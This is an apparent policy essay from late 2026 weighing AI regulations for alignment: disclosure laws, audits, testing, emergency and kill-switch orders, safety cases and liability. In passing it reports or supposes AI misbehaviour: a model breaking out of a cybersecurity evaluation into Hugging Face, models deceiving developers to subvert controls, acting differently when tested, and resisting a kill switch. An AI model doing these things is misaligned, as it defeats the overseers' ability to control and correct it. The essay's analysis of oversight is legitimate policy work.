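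Waiting for certainty could also produce a clumsy law. Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government may regulate harshly and incompetently once it realises that society is about to change. Polls are of limited help in deciding when to regulate, because they mostly measure support for a ban that hasn't yet harmed the people surveyed. It would be more useful to know whether people who had lost a job or a service because of a temporary restriction still wanted the government to extend it.

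### Preparing for failures instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should concentrate on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. They worry that restricting who can develop AI would leave it in a few hands, so that one failure or one bad decision could do enormous damage. If AI systems could find flaws in software, a government that followed their advice would get the flaws fixed and critical services backed up, which would help no matter who owned the AI.

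They base this on a view of AI as "normal technology", which they present as an alternative to thinking about AI in terms of superintelligence. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the view as "a very weak claim" that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. The claim may be modest about the technology, but it has large consequences for policy, because people have usually learned to use powerful technologies safely by surviving accidents.

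Alignment researchers learn from small failures, as they did from the incidents of 2026, and a resilient society can withstand more of them. But resilience could fail if the first serious failure is a system that overpowers its makers, because there may be no recovery. The choice between resilience and a ban therefore depends largely on whether survivable failures will warn people before a catastrophic one. A series of increasingly serious but containable failures would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience. Their argument would be weaker if researchers found that models behaved well in every test until they had an opportunity to do something irreversible, though that finding might come too late.

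Winter and Bullock take the possibility of drastic change more seriously, assuming a real chance that within ten years AI will transform society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Even so, they oppose strict rules for now. They want governments to spend almost unlimited money on the expertise, information and legal powers needed to regulate AI competently, and would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on any given measure. They call this "radical optionality" because it is meant to keep as many choices open as possible.

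They concede that heavier regulation could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers had appeared. They published their essay in April 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so if Cotra's naive extrapolation is right and superintelligence is a year away, a new agency would still be recruiting when it was needed. A ban passed today would have the same problem, because a government would need many of the same people to enforce it.

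## Short of a ban, which rules would help alignment?

A legislature that isn't ready for a ban can still require companies to report their failures, undergo audits, or test models before release, or it can let officials halt a dangerous project. Companies already do some of this voluntarily, but they can easily withdraw those promises, as Anthropic did with one of its own in February 2026.

### The promise to pause

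Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, relied on if-then commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the usual definition: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the safeguards in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

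Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. A regulator would face some of the problems that Anthropic cited as reasons. Anthropic (2026) says that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

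Anthropic also says that governments have acted slowly, and that no company could meet some of the stricter requirements alone. It cites a RAND report which found that the highest standard of protection against model theft is "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argues that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and that a threshold that triggers a pause gives the company a reason not to admit crossing it.

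The old promise was weaker than many people thought. From its second version, the policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and after some hesitation they decided that honesty about this was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. Zvi Mowshowitz is less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

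Anthropic did stop some of its training later that year, so a company can pause without having promised to. The withdrawn commitment mattered because outsiders could have held the company to it. Williams and Freund also point out that if the real problem is that stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

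An agreement among rivals is one way to deal with that problem. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A company that fears being the only careful one has some reason to prefer such an accord to promising alone. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory can break it when complying would hurt its business.

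### Publishing plans and reporting failures

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any significant change to it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

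Reports could help alignment by spreading knowledge of failures. If one company finds that a certain kind of training teaches models to cheat, others can look for the same problem before it causes harm. But if reports go only to officials, other researchers learn nothing from them until the officials publish the findings.

Disclosure laws leave companies free to decide how careful to be. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the company meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A company that published a poor plan and followed it could comply with much of the law.

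There is some evidence that disclosure has changed what companies do, but it is hard to say how much of the change came from the laws. Anthropic says its voluntary policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, well before California required them. The laws have at least made it harder for companies to stop publishing such documents. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and Williams and Freund find these reports broadly consistent with what California and the European Union expect. But they note that the company still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

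Incident reporting can also make a careless company look safer than a careful one. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One monitors all its systems and reports all 20, while the other monitors a tenth of its systems and reports two. The second company would look ten times safer. A good reporting law would therefore require companies to disclose how much they monitor, and would not punish them merely for finding a failure.

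The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require developers to report one kind of incident that is directly about alignment. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, they would have to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. The duty would not apply to deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible because researchers shouldn't have to file a report each time they run such a test. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democrats' committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

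### Independent audits

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An audit can check whether a company follows its own plan, or whether the plan is any good. The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of audit, depending on the size of the company.

Under the bill, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it complies with its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

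Outside reviewers can help alignment by finding what insiders have missed, as METR and Redwood Research did in their voluntary review of OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has also been able to request external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

An auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the failing and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This is a good incentive, but it works only if somebody notices the failing in time to revoke the licence.

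The penalty for a developer could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation that lasts a year. The smallest company that needs a verifier would spend at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, and the fine would be about 11% of that. This is probably enough to make a company hire the verifier, but it may not make much larger companies follow expensive advice.

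The bill would also let the new official in charge raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As methods improve, a new developer could match today's largest models with fewer operations and not be covered.

### Europe's duties on the largest models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice details these duties and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Developers who follow the code must also consider a model's propensities, such as misalignment with human intent, so the code comes closer than the American state laws to regulating alignment itself.

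Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies outside Europe that want European customers therefore have a reason to comply. These powers do little about a model that a company trains elsewhere and uses only internally, for example to do AI research.

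Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatures show that companies will agree to the duties, but the Commission's enforcement powers are too new to show whether fines will lead anyone to align a model better. The code calls for developers to use the best available tests, so its effect on alignment depends on how good those tests are.

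### Testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their bill, S. 2938, would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control and scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Anyone who released an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

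Compulsory testing could improve alignment by making developers fix faults before selling a model. If government testers examine models from every company, they could also notice faults common to all of them. But the bill restricts only release, so a company could keep training a badly misaligned model and using it internally.

Testing is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester therefore needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. That is 300 trials for a rate of 1% and 3 million for a rate of one in a million. A model that handles a million similar tasks a day would fail, on average, 10,000 times a day at a 1% rate and once a day at a rate of one in a million.

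Even 3 million trials would provide evidence only about situations like those tested. The formula assumes that a model behaves the same way outside a test, but a model that can recognise a test might behave differently.

The United States already has a voluntary version. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed officials to develop a framework for reviewing frontier models with their developers. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected that the process was confidential and asked Trump to publish the framework. Keeping individual test questions secret makes some sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But if the government also keeps its criteria secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is testing for alignment or only for hacking and weapons skills.

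A testing law would also need capable testers. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects legislators to ask how leadership and staffing changes have affected the former US AI Safety Institute, which the government has renamed twice. Senator Mark Warner proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a process for testing models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the same few experts have to staff several programmes, Congress would do better to fund one programme properly.

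### Powers to intervene

The American government has already forced a frontier model offline, though not because of its alignment. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5, and the model then identified security flaws and showed how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

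This shows that officials can act fast when they have a suitable law. But export controls are a clumsy way to help alignment, because they restrict who may use a model and don't require anyone to make it safer.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only with a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes.

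This power covers training, which makes it stronger than most of the alternatives. It could help alignment if the stated conditions required the developer to find and fix a fault before resuming. The added time alone would do little. In the earlier worked example with three years left, a 90-day halt would raise the chance of success by less than two percentage points. A good order would therefore have to address a specific danger that somebody has already noticed.

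The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a separate bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and cut off users. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model and its activity records. Alignment researchers would benefit from this, since such records helped Anthropic investigate its own incidents.

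Roll Call says the bill came days after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the bill would cover that attack. The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults, or "other structured testing", and the attack began in a cybersecurity evaluation. A lawyer could argue that testing stops being structured once the model leaves its enclosure. The bill also applies to technology that a company offers to others, but one of the models involved was unreleased. The drafters could not have considered the attack, because the text is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced it, but they should consider it now.

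The bill's listed powers include stopping a model from answering, but not stopping its training. An order could perhaps also stop training, because the bill allows any proportionate action and elsewhere mentions limits on computing power, but it would come only after an incident. A capable system might also interfere with the switch to avoid being stopped, which is itself an alignment problem. Requiring companies to test their switches against a model trained to resist them would make the bill much more useful.

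Congress would have to reconcile the two bills. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through orders issued under that Act, which might prevent Homeland Security from using some of its new power.

### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule that would require developers to make a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, operators of offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants have to make such cases to regulators.

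For an AI system, the argument might begin with the claim that continued training won't lead to a catastrophe. The developer could support this with separate arguments that the model is too weak to cause one, that monitoring would catch any attempt, and that the model has no tendency to try. The developer would have to back each claim with evidence, such as the results of tests in which a model deliberately tried to evade the monitors.

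This rule could help alignment more than the others because a company that wanted to continue would have to produce the missing evidence. If its best argument was that the model is too weak to be dangerous, that argument would stop holding as the model improved. The company would then have a commercial reason to pay for better monitoring, and eventually for alignment research.

Requiring safety cases could also produce a lot of persuasive paperwork without making AI safer. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. An AI company could deceive itself more easily,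 because engineers understand burning fuel far better than anyone understands a neural network's goals.

Anthropic's old voluntary policy required an affirmative case about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic no longer commits to this, though it recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at a new threshold. A law could make that recommendation mandatory, but it would have to specify who judges the argument. The argument should probably go to a regulator that also pays a separate team to look for flaws in it.

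### Liability

Liability law lets people who have been harmed sue those responsible. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out how to make AI safe, so officials don't need to know how in advance.

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a discussion draft, would hold developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, the victim would not have to show what the agent intended or which part of its training went wrong. Crowell & Moring also describe the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, which would let victims of AI hacking sue. Senate negotiators have also drafted a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under a duty of care, a company is usually liable only if it was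 careless, which would bring back the question of how careful a developer has to be.

Liability rewards good results directly, so it suits the moderate accidents that misaligned agents have already caused. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has and won't pay anything if no courts survive. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a company worth $500 billion has an expected loss of only $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

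Legislators could reduce the gap by requiring insurance. They could also adopt law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal to award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk while it can still afford to. Courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and expert witnesses would disagree widely.

Lawsuits can also discourage honesty. A company that expects its incident reports to appear in court may investigate less, or have lawyers write the reports. Congress could protect prompt reports from use in lawsuits while allowing victims to sue over the harm itself. These federal bills are only proposals, so there is no evidence yet of how they would affect developers.

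### What the elections changed

Democrats won the midterms and will control committees, hearings and subpoenas in both houses from January, but they won't be able to pass laws alone. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that they will have fewer than the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, and far fewer than the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. Trump would probably veto any strict AI rules. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

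Bills with sponsors from both parties have better prospects. National Law Review names the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act among them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could get a floor vote in December. Like the superintelligence bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January if it hasn't passed. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Democrat Frank Pallone to chair the committee that handles it.

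The elections may matter most for whether federal law overrides state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and its sponsors are targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Democrats mostly want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. They may lose Republican votes if they remove the restriction on states, but keeping it would prevent states from fixing weaknesses in the federal rules, such as a compute threshold that can only rise.

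Senator Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, has won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards backed by fines. They can get these ideas into hearings and draft bills next year, but making them law would require Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

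### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it measures | Can it stop a training run? | What it rewards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Published plans and known failures | No | Mostly paperwork, with some learning from failures | In force in California, from January in New York |
| Independent audits (SB 315, FRONTIER Act) | Compliance with a plan, or the quality of the plan | Not directly, though a verifier can call for an emergency order | Paperwork in compliance audits, possibly alignment in audits of quality | State law in Illinois, bill in Congress |
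| Duties on the largest models (EU AI Act) | Training compute, then tests and risk assessments | No, but the Commission can withdraw a model from the market | Some of each | In force |
| Testing before release (S. 2938) | Behaviour in government tests | No | Good behaviour in tests | Bill |
| Emergency orders (FRONTIER Act) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, for up to 90 days at a time | Fixing a danger that officials have found | Bill |
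| Shutdown orders (AI Kill Switch Act) | Incidents that have happened | Not explicitly | Being able to switch a system off | Bill |
| Safety cases | The strength of an argument | Yes | Alignment if the judges are good, otherwise paperwork | Proposal |
| Liability (CLAIM Act) | Harm that has happened | No | Avoiding harm the company can afford to pay for | Discussion draft |

Most of the rules already in force can't stop a training run. They are easier to pass because companies can comply without changing their plans much. Still, they could make stronger rules work better, since a regulator can't judge a safety case or issue a sensible emergency order without knowing what is happening inside the companies.

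### Triggers without an alignment test

A regulator would need a test for alignment to reward it directly, and there is no agreed test. A system that behaves well in every trial may be aligned, or it may behave well only when there are signs that it is being tested. Examining the model's internals doesn't yet show which is true, as Anthropic found after its own incidents.

The FRONTIER Act delegates the choice of benchmarks and methods. Organisations that want to become verifiers would propose their own, and the official who licenses them would decide whether these were adequate. Delegation works well when experts know something that legislators don't, but experts don't know which tests of alignment are adequate either. An official choosing between two proposed tests would have no better test to check them against.

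The bill's definition of safe enough doesn't help much. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how large it would be. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2%. One expert might put that chance at 0.01% and another at 5%, and no existing test could show which was right.

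Rules with staged triggers avoid some of this difficulty by starting with an easier question: whether a system could do great harm if it were misaligned. If a model can't plan more than a few minutes ahead, its developer doesn't need to prove that its goals are good. Once a model crosses a set level of capability, the developer has to add safeguards that would work even if the model were misaligned, such as sealed computers and constant monitoring. Testers can check these safeguards by having people or another model try to get past them. The developer has to show that the model is aligned only if it reaches a still higher level, where it could defeat any such safeguard.

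This is a sensible way to postpone the hardest question, but it depends on recognising each level in time. In a note of 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold and the next one with a single threshold. A model reaches it if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

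METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed its threshold. METR also used a later baseline period than the threshold does, and AI did not account for all of the speed-up. Crossing the threshold wouldn't trigger a pause anyway. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 would then commit Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap, which are not hard commitments.

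A law could attach a firmer restriction to the same kind of trigger. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. But the trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to build the safeguards. If a company takes 18 months to get from the trigger to a dangerous system, and the safeguards take 12, they are ready six months early. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but doesn't speed up work on the safeguards, the company gets there in nine months, and the safeguards are three months late unless the law stops the capability research.

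At the highest capability level, where safeguards no longer suffice, whether development continues depends on who has the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to justify an emergency order, so development will usually continue if nobody can tell whether a system is aligned. It should stop in that situation if developers must instead justify continuing with a safety case. A strict regulator applying that rule would come close to banning the most capable systems until alignment research produced a convincing test, while a lenient one would accept the best argument available, even if it wasn't good enough.
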